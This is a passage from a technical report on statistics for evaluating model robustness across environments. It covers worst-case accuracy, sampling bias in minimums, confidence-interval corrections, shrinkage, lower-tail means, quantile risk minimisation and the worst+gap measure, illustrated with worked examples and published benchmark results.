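All of this assumes that the environments are independent draws from the population where the model will be used. Benchmark environments rarely meet this condition, because dataset builders choose them for being available or for looking different from each other. If 59 hospitals use scanners from only three manufacturers, they may provide little more information than three independent draws would. The uniform-errors paper applied 15 kinds of image corruption to each of the four styles in PACS, which produced 64 environments, including the originals,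 but still only four styles. But if a builder looks for the most unusual environments, A_min may be lower than it would be for a random sample of the same size.

The formula describes one fixed model, but leave-one-environment-out testing trains K models. To apply the formula anyway, *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* assumes that adding a training environment does not make a model's worst case worse, which is plausible but not established by the proof.

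### Too few examples

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% in every environment, and each environment has 100 test examples. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 4 percentage points. The expected lowest measured accuracy is about 74% for ten environments and 71% for fifty, although no environment is harder than the others. The table gives approximate expected minimums, in percent, for other test sizes.

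| Examples per environment | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 70.6 |
| 400 | 77.9 | 76.9 | 75.4 |
| 1,600 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 77.7 |

Dividing the same test data more finely lowers the minimum faster, because the number of environments rises while each one shrinks. With 5,000 examples in total, the expected minimum falls from about 79% for five environments to 71% for fifty and 65% for a hundred. Similarly, Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people equally into between five and 150 groups and found that the more groups there were, the more the measured difference between the highest and lowest accuracy exceeded the true difference on average.

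Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, discuss the effect on worst-group accuracy. They used style transfer, which redraws an image in the style of another, to build image datasets with up to 400 groups, one for each combination of 20 subjects and 20 styles. For G groups whose accuracies have mean μ and standard deviation σ, they give the expected minimum as

$$\mu - \sigma\sqrt{2\ln G}.$$

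This is an approximation for large numbers of normally distributed accuracies, and it exaggerates the drop when there are few groups. For ten groups with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 4 points, it gives 71% instead of 74%.

In experiments by Mussard and colleagues, worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero on two of the smaller datasets as the number of groups increased. They attribute this to the datasets' small size, but also note that adding groups makes it more likely that one of them is really hard. Another of their experiments gives better evidence that noise matters. With 64 groups, choosing between models by average accuracy over the three worst validation groups, instead of accuracy on the single worst, led to higher worst-group test accuracy on five of six datasets. The gain was ten points on bird images, but on aircraft images it was small enough to be chance.

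The two errors can partly cancel. If true accuracies vary uniformly between 60% and 90% and each environment has 100 examples, the expected measured minimum is about 65% for K = 4 and 58% for K = 20. The true worst case is 60%, so the estimate is too high for K = 4 and too low for K = 20.

Minimums from benchmarks with different numbers of environments or different test sizes therefore cannot be compared directly. A model that is 80% accurate in every environment has an expected minimum of about 78% on a benchmark with four environments of 400 examples, and about 71% on one with fifty environments of 100. A developer can remove this difference by repeatedly sampling the same number of environments from each benchmark, and the same number of examples from each environment, then averaging each benchmark's minimums. The benchmarks may still differ in difficulty.

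### How reliable is the result for environment 5?

In the worked example, all four models have their lowest accuracy in environment 5 (model C has the same accuracy in all five), which has only 100 examples. Model A's accuracy there is 58%, with a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 68%. Its next-lowest accuracy is 89%, so there is little doubt that environment 5 is its worst, but the estimate of its accuracy there is imprecise.

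For model B, it is not even clear which environment is worst. B scored 80% in environment 5 and 81% in environment 4, and the interval for environment 5 runs from 72% to 88%. B passed the 75% acceptance threshold in the previous section, but a model with a true accuracy of 75% would score 80% or more on 100 examples about 15% of the time. Model D has the same problem.

### Simultaneous confidence intervals

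Before correcting A_min, a developer has to decide whether it should estimate the lowest true accuracy among the tested environments or the true accuracy of the environment that scored lowest, which may not be the worst one. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the corresponding distinction for randomised experiments in which someone picks the best of several options, and argues that the best correction depends on which of the two is the target. The statistics are the same for a minimum, with the signs reversed.

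Ordinary confidence intervals work badly for the lowest of several scores. A 95% interval has a 2.5% chance of lying entirely below the true value. If all environments have equal true accuracy, the interval around the lowest score contains that accuracy only about 78% of the time with ten environments and 28% with fifty. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 90% intervals around the highest of many estimates. The intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time when the true values were all equal, and 89% of the time when they differed widely.

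The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction. For five environments and an overall confidence of 95%, the developer divides the permitted 5% error rate by five and calculates a 99% interval for each environment. This means extending each interval by 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.96. With at least 95% probability, every interval from L_k to U_k then contains the true accuracy a_k, and so

$$\min_k L_k \;\le\; \min_k a_k \;\le\; \min_k U_k.$$

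For model A, the lowest true accuracy is between 45% and 71%. For model B, it is between 70% (the lower limit in environment 5) and 84% (the upper limit in environment 3).

This method assumes that each interval is valid on its own and that the developer fixed the list of environments in advance. The measurements do not have to be independent. The intervals tend to be wider than necessary, but they widen slowly as the number of environments grows. With fifty environments, the multiplier is 3.29.

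A developer who only wants to show that every tested environment meets a threshold can use ordinary one-sided 95% lower limits, without the correction. The lowest of these limits cannot be above the limit for the truly worst environment, so it exceeds the true worst-case accuracy only if that one limit does. Model B's lower limit in environment 5 is 80 − 1.645 × 4 = 73.4%, so the data do not establish that B meets a 75% threshold.

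The correction is less reliable when the lowest-scoring environment is not the true worst. Neufeld and colleagues simulated the equivalent problem of selecting the highest-scoring candidate, where one candidate was truly better than the others, which were all equal. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal confidence of 90% contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected. In those cases, ordinary intervals never contained the true value.

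Neufeld and colleagues argue that an interval should have its stated coverage for whichever candidate is selected, because people act on that selection. When the candidates are environments, a developer might withdraw a model from the hospital where it scored lowest. Neufeld and colleagues accept that this stricter guarantee can require intervals so wide that they are almost useless.

*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compares two ways to get narrower intervals. One corrects only for candidates that could plausibly have won. The other, a hybrid, uses an interval conditional on the selection when one candidate is clearly ahead and a simultaneous interval otherwise. The hybrid intervals were narrower on average in every simulated setting, but they lack the stricter guarantee.

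For large collections of overlapping groups, *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) uses bootstrap resampling to calculate bounds that hold for all the groups at once. A developer can use these bounds to flag groups with poor results or certify that a group's results are adequate.

### Finding the worst environment on one half of the data

Another remedy is to choose the worst environment with one set of examples and measure accuracy in it with another. The developer randomly divides each environment's examples into two halves, finds the environment with the lowest accuracy on the first halves, and reports that environment's accuracy on its second half. Sampling error in the first half doesn't affect the second, so the result is an unbiased estimate of accuracy in the chosen environment, and an ordinary confidence interval from the second half is valid for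 it.

However, the result overestimates the lowest true accuracy on average whenever the first halves might identify the wrong environment. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves the equivalent for a maximum. The highest sample average is too high on average, and the split-sample estimate is too low on average unless all the candidates that could be selected are equally good. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, a classifier's true error was 50%, but reporting the lowest error over many settings gave 41.7%, and a cross-validated version of sample splitting gave 54.2%.

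The bias from splitting can also be larger than the bias it was meant to remove. Suppose one environment has a true accuracy of 70%, nine others have 80%, and each has 100 examples. The ordinary minimum averages about 69%, close to the true minimum of 70%. With 50 examples per half, the developer picks the worst environment only about 56% of the time, and the split-sample estimate averages about 74%. If all ten environments had a true accuracy of 80%, splitting would be unbiased and the ordinary minimum would be 6 points too low. The developer does not know in advance which case applies.

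Statisticians have proved that, for normally distributed measurements and many other kinds, no estimator of the extreme is unbiased for every possible set of true values. Van Hasselt explains that a reasonable estimate changes smoothly with the data, whereas the true extreme has a kink where one candidate overtakes another.

Splitting also halves the data available for the final measurement. Model A's interval in environment 5 would widen from about 10 points either way to 14. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes swapping the roles of the two halves and averaging the two results, which reduces the variance but not the bias.

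### Shrinking noisy estimates towards the mean

A low score from 100 examples is more likely to be bad luck than an equally low score from 4,000. Shrinkage uses this fact by moving each measured accuracy towards the average, and moving the noisiest ones furthest. If true accuracies have variance τ² between environments and A_k has sampling variance σ_k², the estimate is

$$\hat{a}_k = \bar{A} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2}\,(A_k - \bar{A}).$$

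The developer can estimate τ² with the correction from the section on the standard deviation, which gives a τ of about 14.4 points for model A. The fraction for environment 5 is then 0.89, and the estimated accuracy there rises from 58% to about 61%.

*Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) sets out the usual assumptions that the true values come from a normal distribution and that the measurements vary normally around them. The adjustment disappears as the number of examples grows, so large environments keep roughly their measured accuracy. In tests that included hospital readmission data, *Model-based metrics* (2021) found that a related method reduced errors most for small patient groups and made little difference for large ones.

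Shrinkage tends to make the minimum too high. Suppose ten environments have a mean accuracy of 80%, a true standard deviation of 3 points and a standard error of 4 points each. Measured accuracies then have a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected lowest measurement is about 72%, the expected lowest true accuracy is 75%, and the expected lowest shrunken estimate is 77%. If the assumptions hold, the environment that scored lowest has an expected true accuracy of 77%, because it is often not the worst environment. As an estimate of the lowest true accuracy, 77% is two points too high.

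The normality assumption matters most for the environments that concern a developer. If nine hospitals are alike and the tenth uses an incompatible scanner, moving the tenth's estimate towards the others hides part of a real failure. The mathematical guarantees for the James–Stein estimator, the best-known version, concern total squared error over all the groups, not the error for any one of them. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) applies this estimator to ten New York hospitals and cautions that no one can be sure it improved those estimates, because the true values are unknown.

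Five environments are also too few to estimate τ² well. For model B, the estimate is zero, so the formula moves all five accuracies to the average of 82%. This includes environment 1, where B scored 84% on 4,000 examples with a standard error of only 0.6 points. *SureMap* (2024) proposes a shrinkage method for groups of unequal size that uses the data to estimate which amount of shrinkage will give the smallest error.

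### Minimum test sizes

A developer can also require a minimum number of examples before an environment counts towards A_min. For a 95% interval that extends h either way around an accuracy p, the number needed is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{h^2}.$$

At 80% accuracy, this is 246 examples for an interval of 5 points either way and 683 for 3 points. The formula assumes independent examples, so 246 images from ten patients would not be enough. For measures such as the share of sick patients a model detects, n counts only the sick patients. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical prediction models, found no training method that consistently improved worst-case performance over ERM. However, its results were imprecise because some groups were small and some outcomes rare, so it may have missed real differences.

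The toolbox *meval* (2025) can enforce such a rule by letting users set a minimum group size, and it gives a confidence interval with every result. But excluding small environments makes A_min too high if they are harder than the rest. In the worked example, a minimum of 200 examples would exclude environment 5 and raise model A's worst-case accuracy from 58% to 89%. Lum and colleagues also warn that removing small groups of people from an analysis can marginalise them further. A minimum size is better used as a target for collecting data. If more data can't be collected, the developer can report the small environment separately with its confidence interval.

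### Why the choice of environments still matters

None of these four remedies corrects for missing environments. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) partly addresses this by removing the need to list groups in advance. It uses features that the developer selects to estimate performance in the worst subpopulation above a given share of the data. It also estimates the share above which every subpopulation has acceptable performance. This can reveal failures on combinations of features that nobody had thought to check, such as older patients with a particular type of scan. But the method only reweights the kinds of example already in the data, so it cannot reveal failures on other kinds.

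*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an idea of how much the choice of environments can change the conclusions of a study of image classifiers. The researchers collected 36 datasets covering ten tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned models on one dataset and tested them on held-out data from it and on the task's other datasets, which gave 172 pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets. They trained more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures.

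The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy took four different forms:

| Pattern | Example pair | What a developer would conclude from this pair |
|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy | Clip art and sketches in DomainNet | Choose the model with the best ID accuracy |
| Similar ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy | Sketches and photographs in PACS | ID accuracy cannot identify the robust models |
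| OOD accuracy near zero for every model | Infographics and quick drawings in DomainNet | No model generalises |
| No clear relationship | Two camera locations in Terra Incognita | ID accuracy is almost uninformative |

A minimum is especially sensitive to these differences. Adding one pair like infographics and quick drawings would bring every model's A_min close to zero, even if their minimums differed widely before.

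On average over the study, the architecture Deit had the lowest OOD error, 36.4%, and DenseNet169 had the highest, 44.3%. But among models with similar ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy, Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking seemed largely random from one dataset pair to another. A benchmark with four environments could therefore easily favour an architecture that does worse over a wider set.

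Calibration had a strong positive correlation with OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita but a strong negative one on FMoW. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have confidently drawn a general conclusion that the other contradicts.

Across 172 pairs of whole datasets, Wenzel and colleagues never found that higher ID accuracy systematically went with lower OOD accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues later found negative correlations, but in selected subsets of the OOD data, so the two results are compatible.

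The study also supports testing in several environments. Wenzel and colleagues compared several predictors of accuracy on an OOD dataset, including ID accuracy and accuracy on artificially corrupted images, and the best was average accuracy on the task's other OOD datasets. But this result is about how well the measure ranks models on a typical new dataset, and does not show that the minimum over tested datasets predicts the minimum over new ones. The 172 pairs are also far from independent, because they reuse the same 36 datasets in different combinations.

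## Measures that combine or lie between the three

Researchers have proposed several measures that combine the average, standard deviation and minimum, or that lie between the average and the minimum. One useful test of such a measure is that a model's score should not get worse if the model becomes more accurate in one environment and less accurate in none. The average and the minimum pass this test, but the standard deviation fails because it ranks model B ahead of model D, although D is at least as accurate in every environment.

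In finance, the same test is called monotonicity. *Monetary Measures of Risk* (2018) describes it as the requirement that if one investment gains at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk should not be higher. The variance of the gains fails this test too.

### Average minus a multiple of the standard deviation

*DGSAM* (2025), which proposes a training method for image classifiers, recommends reporting the standard deviation across environments alongside the average. It argues that a high average may come from test environments that closely resemble the training data. An earlier method, SAGM, had a higher average than ERM, but its accuracy was only slightly higher, or was lower, in two environments where ERM did particularly badly.

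Two numbers don't give a ranking when they disagree, so one option is to subtract a multiple of one from the other:

$$\bar{A} - \lambda s.$$

With λ = 1, model A scores 71.0, B 80.6, C 70.0 and D 78.1. B comes first, so this measure fails the test.

Calculus shows when this happens. If A_k rises slightly, the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \lambda\,\frac{A_k - \bar{A}}{s}\right).$$

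This is negative when A_k is more than s/λ above the average. With λ = 1, improving a model in an environment where its accuracy is already more than one standard deviation above average lowers its score. No accuracy can be more than s√(K − 1) above the average, so raising an accuracy never lowers the score if λ is at most 1/√(K − 1). For five environments this limit is 0.5, and at that value D scores 81.5 and B scores 81.3. The limit approaches zero as K grows. This agrees with *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023), which finds that adding any positive multiple of the standard deviation to an expected loss gives a measure that is not monotonic in general.

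Dividing the average by the standard deviation has the same problem. In an example from *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025), an investment with three equally likely results, −0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, has a ratio of 0.81. Raising the best result to 2.4 reduces the ratio to 0.80. The same paper describes a fix for a related measure, which is to set aside whatever amount of the gains makes the resulting score highest. For Ā − s, this means capping the accuracies of B and D at about 82.8%. Both models then score 80.6, while the scores of A and C don't change.

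The original score could be justified as a forecast. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, point out that if results across environments follow a normal distribution, the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation is a quantile. About 84% of environments would then have an accuracy above Ā − s. But a normal distribution is symmetric, so D's very good result in environment 1 counts as evidence that equally bad results are likely elsewhere, though D's other four accuracies give no sign of this.

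An unusually good result is sometimes a warning. In the coloured-digits example, the colour model is more accurate than the digit model in all three tested environments, so no measure that respects improvement can rank the digit model first. Ā − λs ranks it first only if λ is above 2.45, but the limit for respecting improvement with three environments is 0.71. No measure can therefore always respect improvement in the tested environments and also use the spread of accuracy across them to reject a shortcut like this one. For a model like D, it would be better to find out why accuracy is so high in environment 1.

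### The lower-tail mean

The lower-tail mean is the average accuracy over the m environments where the model does worst. If A_(1) is the lowest accuracy, A_(2) the second lowest, and so on, it is

$$T_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{(j)}.$$

The lower-tail mean equals the minimum when m = 1 and the average when m = K. In finance, the corresponding average over the worst losses is called "conditional value-at-risk", "expected tail loss" or "superquantile". The table gives the lower-tail mean for each model in the worked example.

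| Worst environments included | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minimum) | 58.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 73.5 | 80.5 | 70.0 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 79.0 | 81.0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| 4 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 70.0 | 81.5 |
| 5 (average) | 84.0 | 82.0 | 70.0 | 84.8 |

Raising one accuracy never lowers this measure, whatever the value of m, because it cannot lower any value in the sorted list. But it may leave the measure unchanged. B and D, for example, tie for every m below 5 because they differ only in the environment where each does best.

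The choice of m can change the ranking, and model A comes first when m = 4. One way to choose m is by how unevenly people might use the model across environments. T_m is the lowest possible weighted average accuracy when no environment has a weight above 1/m. Eastwood and colleagues prove a more general version of this result in an appendix. If no hospital will supply more than half of the patients, model A's overall accuracy across the five hospitals will be at least 73.5%. If none will supply more than a quarter, it will be at least 82.0%. The maximum share need not correspond to a whole number of environments. If it is 40%, the two worst environments each get a weight of 0.4, the third worst gets 0.2, and A's guaranteed accuracy is 76.8%. These guarantees ignore sampling error and, like the one from the minimum, do not cover untested environments.

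The lower-tail mean is also less sensitive than the minimum to one noisy result. In the earlier example of ten environments, each with a true accuracy of 80% and 100 test examples, the expected mean of the two lowest accuracies is about 75%, roughly one point above the expected minimum. Mussard and colleagues selected models using the average over the three worst groups, which is a lower-tail mean with m = 3.

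*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) warns that the tail mean depends on an estimated threshold for which results belong to the tail, and so can be sensitive to small changes near that threshold. The effect is limited when m is fixed, because an error of x points in one accuracy then changes T_m by at most x/m points, compared with x/K for the average and up to x for the minimum.

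### Worst episodes in few-shot recognition

*Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition* gives lower-tail means for real classifiers. Each test is an "episode", a small, randomly generated task. The researchers pick five classes, give the model one or five labelled images of each, and test it on 15 other images of each, 75 in total. They run 500 episodes and report the average accuracy, the worst accuracy, the mean of the ten worst and the mean of the hundred worst. The table shows accuracies in percent for five methods on the mini-ImageNet dataset, with one labelled image per class.

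| | Average | Standard deviation | Worst episode | Ten worst | Hundred worst | Average minus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR-DC | 68.57 | 10.28 | 37.33 | 42.72 | 53.54 | 37.73 |
| CGCS | 67.02 | 10.20 | 38.70 | 44.00 | 53.50 | 36.42 |
| S2M2_R | 64.93 | 9.18 | 37.58 | 42.87 | 53.40 | 37.39 |
| MixtFSL | 64.31 | 9.87 | 30.67 | 35.07 | 46.68 | 34.70 |
| Negative-Cosine | 61.72 | 10.12 | 24.27 | 36.13 | 46.92 | 31.36 |

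S2M2_R trails LR-DC by 3.64 points on average but leads by 0.25 in the worst episode. On the intermediate measures, it leads by 0.15 points over the ten worst episodes and trails by 0.14 over the hundred worst. One test image accounts for 1.3 points of an episode's accuracy, so the 0.25-point lead is less than one image. The two methods are practically equal in bad episodes, and LR-DC is clearly better in the others.

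The researchers claim that accuracy in the worst episode and mean accuracy over the ten worst rank the methods consistently. This is mostly true, but MixtFSL beats Negative-Cosine by 6.4 points in the worst episode and trails it by 1.1 points over the ten worst. The difference is probably due to a single very bad episode, which has less weight in the ten-worst mean.

They also use the average minus three standard deviations as a substitute for the worst case. About 0.7 of 500 draws from a normal distribution would fall below this level, so it is a reasonable guess at the lowest of 500 accuracies. It would be far too low a guess for five environments, where the expected minimum is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. For any distribution, at most 10% of results can fall at or below this level.

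In the table, the substitute is within half a point of the actual worst accuracy for LR-DC and S2M2_R but seven points too high for Negative-Cosine. For CGCS with five labelled images per class, the substitute is 60.9% and the actual worst accuracy is 49.3%. The researchers found that the substitute tracked the worst case better than the average or the standard deviation did, but accept that it is far from perfect.

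The classes and images in every episode come at random from the same collection, so episodes are not environments in this report's sense. A bad episode may just combine classes that look alike with unhelpful labelled images. The study is useful evidence about how these statistics behave, but not about how well the classifiers handle a new camera or hospital.

### Lower quantiles

A lower quantile is the accuracy that a chosen share of environments fall at or below. WILDS uses the 10th percentile for its Amazon reviews. In the worked example, the 40th percentile is the second-lowest of the five accuracies. It is 89% for A, 81% for B, 70% for C and 81% for D.

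Quantiles respect improvement for the same reason as the lower-tail mean, but they don't depend on how far the results below the cut-off fall short of it. Model A has the highest 40th percentile despite its 58% accuracy in environment 5. If that accuracy fell to zero, A would still have the highest 40th percentile, whereas its lower-tail mean over two environments would fall from 73.5% to 44.5%.

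A developer can also fix an accuracy threshold and report the share of environments in which a model reaches it. At a threshold of 75%, this share is four out of five for A, all five for B and D, and none for C. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies this kind of goal theoretically and gives the example of one model with a 30% error in every environment and another with no errors in half of them and a 50% error in the rest. ERM would choose the second model because its average error is lower, at 25%. At an accuracy threshold of 70%, the first model passes everywhere and the second passes in half of the environments. At 75%, the first passes nowhere and the second still passes in half, so raising the threshold can reverse the ranking in favour of the less even model.

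### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood and colleagues use a quantile as a training objective. They argue that a model with a good average can fail in a large share of environments, while training for the worst case sacrifices performance to guard against environments that may be very unlikely. They assume that environments come from a probability distribution Q. If R^e(f) is the expected loss of model f in environment e, quantile risk minimisation looks for the model with the smallest t that satisfies

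$$\Pr_{e \sim Q}\big(R^e(f) \le t\big) \ge \alpha.$$

With α = 0.9, the loss is at most t in at least 90% of environments. Applied to accuracy, the measure gives the level that the model reaches with 90% probability in a new environment drawn from Q. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, ignoring environments with zero probability. Setting α = 0.5 gives the median, which equals the average if the distribution of losses is symmetric.

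The training algorithm, EQRM, has to estimate this distribution from a limited number of training environments. At each step, it calculates the average loss in each environment, places a normal curve around each loss, and adds the curves to form a smooth distribution. It then adjusts the model to reduce the α-quantile of this distribution. Without smoothing, the estimate would imply that no new environment could be worse than the worst training environment.

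A disadvantage of smoothing is that, under the standard rule, the estimated quantile does not respect improvement, even though the true one does. This is because the rule widens the curves when the losses are more spread out. When the rule is applied to the error rates in the worked example, the accuracy reached with 90% probability is 79.6% for B and 74.8% for D. D's figure is lower because its excellent result in environment 1 widens the curves around its other four results.

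As α approaches 1, spread dominates the objective and training makes the losses equal, as a strong V-REx penalty does. EQRM therefore also tends to predict the target from its effect instead of its cause when the noise in the target varies between environments. Eastwood and colleagues see this as an advantage for someone who wants steady performance, because the error of a causal predictor grows without limit as the target becomes noisier. Their argument is reasonable as long as the relationship between the target and its effect stays the same.

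#### Results with many environments

Eastwood and colleagues trained EQRM on images from 243 iWildCam cameras and tested it on images from 48 others. The table gives the loss over the test cameras, where lower is better. Each percentage column gives the loss that a model did not exceed on that share of the cameras.

| | Average | 50% | 75% | 90% | 99% | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
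| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 6.95 | 7.46 |
| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

ERM beat IRM on average, at the median and on the worst camera, but IRM did better at the 75% and 90% levels. A quantile can therefore rank methods differently from both the average and the worst case. EQRM with α = 0.90 did best at the 90% level, and EQRM with α = 0.99 did best at the 99% level. But EQRM with α = 0.75 did not have the lowest loss at the 75% level, and it did worse than ERM on the worst camera.

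With 48 cameras, the 90% level depends on about five of them, and the 99% level on the worst one or two. EQRM also had a lower average loss than ERM, although its objective does not target the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the WILDS test cameras are harder than the training ones.

The second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, has 43,793 test environments, each a group of molecules. ERM's average loss was 0.051 and its worst was 16.04, while EQRM with α = 0.99 had an average of 0.053 and a worst of 7.16. A single molecule could account for this large reduction in the worst loss, because the environments have only 3.6 examples each on average. The comparison with other methods is unreliable because the table appears to contain a copying error. IRM and group DRO have exactly the same quantiles as on iWildCam, and IRM's average of 0.073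 is impossible if three quarters of its losses are at least 0.52.

#### What the probability means

α can be read as a probability only if the training and test environments are drawn independently from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues accept that this is rarely true, for example because hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest training on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals and then deploying the model in all US hospitals, but note that even this would not cover hospitals that open later.

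A developer could check the claim with 100 other randomly chosen hospitals. Ignoring sampling error within each hospital, the developer could be about 98% confident that at least 90% of all hospitals have an accuracy at or above the fifth-lowest measured. With only five test hospitals, there is a 59% chance that none is among the worst 10%, so the results give little information about the 10th percentile.

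For this reason, Eastwood and colleagues report only averages on five DomainBed datasets, which have four or six environments each. EQRM averaged 64.1%, ERM 63.3% and CORAL 64.6%. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that averages hid the progress Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz failed to find. Their iWildCam results make this plausible, but nobody can confirm it on datasets with so few environments.

In the coloured-digits experiment, α can't be interpreted as a real probability. EQRM, trained on two environments, reached 71.4% accuracy in the environment with reversed colours, but the researchers used the test environment to choose α from values between 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Two training environments are too few to estimate the probability of such rare events, so at these values α only controls how strongly training penalises unequal losses.

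### The worst+gap measure

*Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* proposes a measure for leave-one-environment-out testing with at least three environments. If E_max and E_min are the largest and smallest of the K test errors, the measure is

$$E_{\max} + \frac{E_{\max} - E_{\min}}{K-2},$$

and lower values are better. The first term is the worst-case error. The second adds a share of the gap between the worst and best results, on the grounds that an environment nobody tested may be worse still. For model B, the errors range from 16% to 20%, so the score is 20 + 4/3 = 21.3. Model D scores 20 + 18/3 = 26.0, C scores 30.0 and A scores 53.3.

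The researchers support the measure with two theorems about a fixed model. Both assume that the number of possible environments is much larger than K. The first also assumes that the K errors are independent draws from a uniform distribution between a and b. The researchers combine the expected value of the largest error, derived in the previous section, with a limit on how far it can stray from that value. With probability at least 1 − δ², they conclude,

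$$\text{true worst error} = \frac{K+1}{K}\,E_{\max} + O\!\left(\frac{b-a}{K\delta}\right),$$

where the last term is an error of at most some constant times the expression in brackets.

This only weakly supports the formula, because b − a appears only in the error term, which could be positive or negative. The constant also has to be very large when a model does almost equally well everywhere. For a model with a 30% error in every environment, the true worst error is 30%, but with four environments the main term gives 37.5%. The uniform assumption supports a similar formula more directly. The expected gap is (b − a)(K − 1)/(K + 1), and E_max falls short of b by (b − a)/(K + 1) on average. Adding the gap divided by K − 1 to E_max therefore gives an unbiased estimate of b, and dividing by K − 2 instead gives a slightly more cautious one.

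The second theorem gives the exact formula. It assumes that the largest observed error, E_max, is within (b − a)/K of b, and the smallest is within (b − a)/K of a. The gap between these two errors is then at least (b − a)(K − 2)/K, so b − a is at most K/(K − 2) times the gap. The true worst error exceeds E_max by at most (b − a)/K, which is at most the gap divided by K − 2.

But the assumption already limits how far the true worst error can be from the observed one. If four errors come from a uniform distribution, the assumption holds only about 43% of the time, although the resulting bound holds about 70% of the time. The bound is even less reliable when serious failures are rare.

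#### Tests against a known worst case

To compare worst+gap with the average, the researchers needed to know each algorithm's true worst case. They therefore modified five datasets so that they could test a model in every environment they defined:

| Dataset | Possible environments | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| SR-CMNIST | 101 | How often a digit's colour agrees with its label |
| C-Cats&Dogs | 101 | How often an image's colour agrees with its label |
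| L-CIFAR10 | 101 | How often a coloured line agrees with the label |
| PACS-corrupted | 64 | Four image styles, each unaltered or with one of 15 corruptions |
| VLCS-corrupted | 64 | Four photograph collections, altered in the same way |

They gave 14 algorithms from DomainBed a few of these environments and calculated both measures by leave-one-environment-out testing. They then trained each algorithm on all the given environments and recorded its highest error over the full set. A good measure should rank the algorithms in the same order as this true worst error. Rank correlation measures this agreement on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders.

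For the coloured digits, colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of images in most of the given environments, and in 10% to 20% in the rest. The researchers tried three ratios of the two kinds of environment at four sizes each, giving 12 settings of 4 to 24 environments. The table lists the rank correlations for worst+gap first and then for the average, each averaged over three repetitions.

| Size | Ratio 3:1 | Ratio 4:1 | Ratio 5:1 |
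|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (4 to 6 environments) | 0.42, 0.17 | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.60, −0.46 |
| 2 (8 to 12) | 0.64, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.47 | 0.77, 0.32 |
| 3 (12 to 18) | 0.78, 0.54 | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.86, 0.39 |
| 4 (16 to 24) | 0.76, 0.54 | 0.91, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.24 |

Worst+gap has the higher correlation in all 12 settings, and the average usually does worst at the 5:1 ratio. A simple calculation shows why. With five environments where colour helps and one where colour agrees with only 10% of labels, a model that uses only colour has an average error of 27.5%, close to the digit model's 25%. With seven such helpful environments instead of five, the colour model would have the lower average error. Worst+gap ranks the two models correctly, giving 110% for the colour model and 25% for the digit model, although 110% is not a possible error rate.

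On C-Cats&Dogs, the correlations were 0.25 to 0.64 for worst+gap and −0.55 to 0.22 for the average. On L-CIFAR10, they were 0.60 to 0.81 for worst+gap and 0.23 to 0.67 for the average.

The advantage was much smaller on the two datasets without an artificial shortcut. The researchers gave the algorithms one or two randomly chosen corruptions of each style or collection and ran each setting three times, for 12 comparisons in total. Worst+gap had the higher correlation in all 12, but its mean was 0.71 against 0.64 for average accuracy, and the smallest difference was 0.004. In a further test, both measures did worse when one PACS style was left out of the given environments. With one corruption of each remaining style, the mean correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.49 for worst+gap and from 0.67 to 0.33 for average accuracy.

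The researchers also checked which algorithm each measure would select. On the coloured digits, worst+gap selected the best algorithm in 25 of 36 runs and the average in nine. But group DRO was the best algorithm in 28 runs, so always choosing it without testing would have picked the best algorithm slightly more often than worst+gap did. On C-Cats&Dogs, the algorithm selected by worst+gap had a true worst error 10.1 points above the best available, compared with 39.3 points for the one selected by the average. On L-CIFAR10, the figures were 2.1 and 3.0 points.

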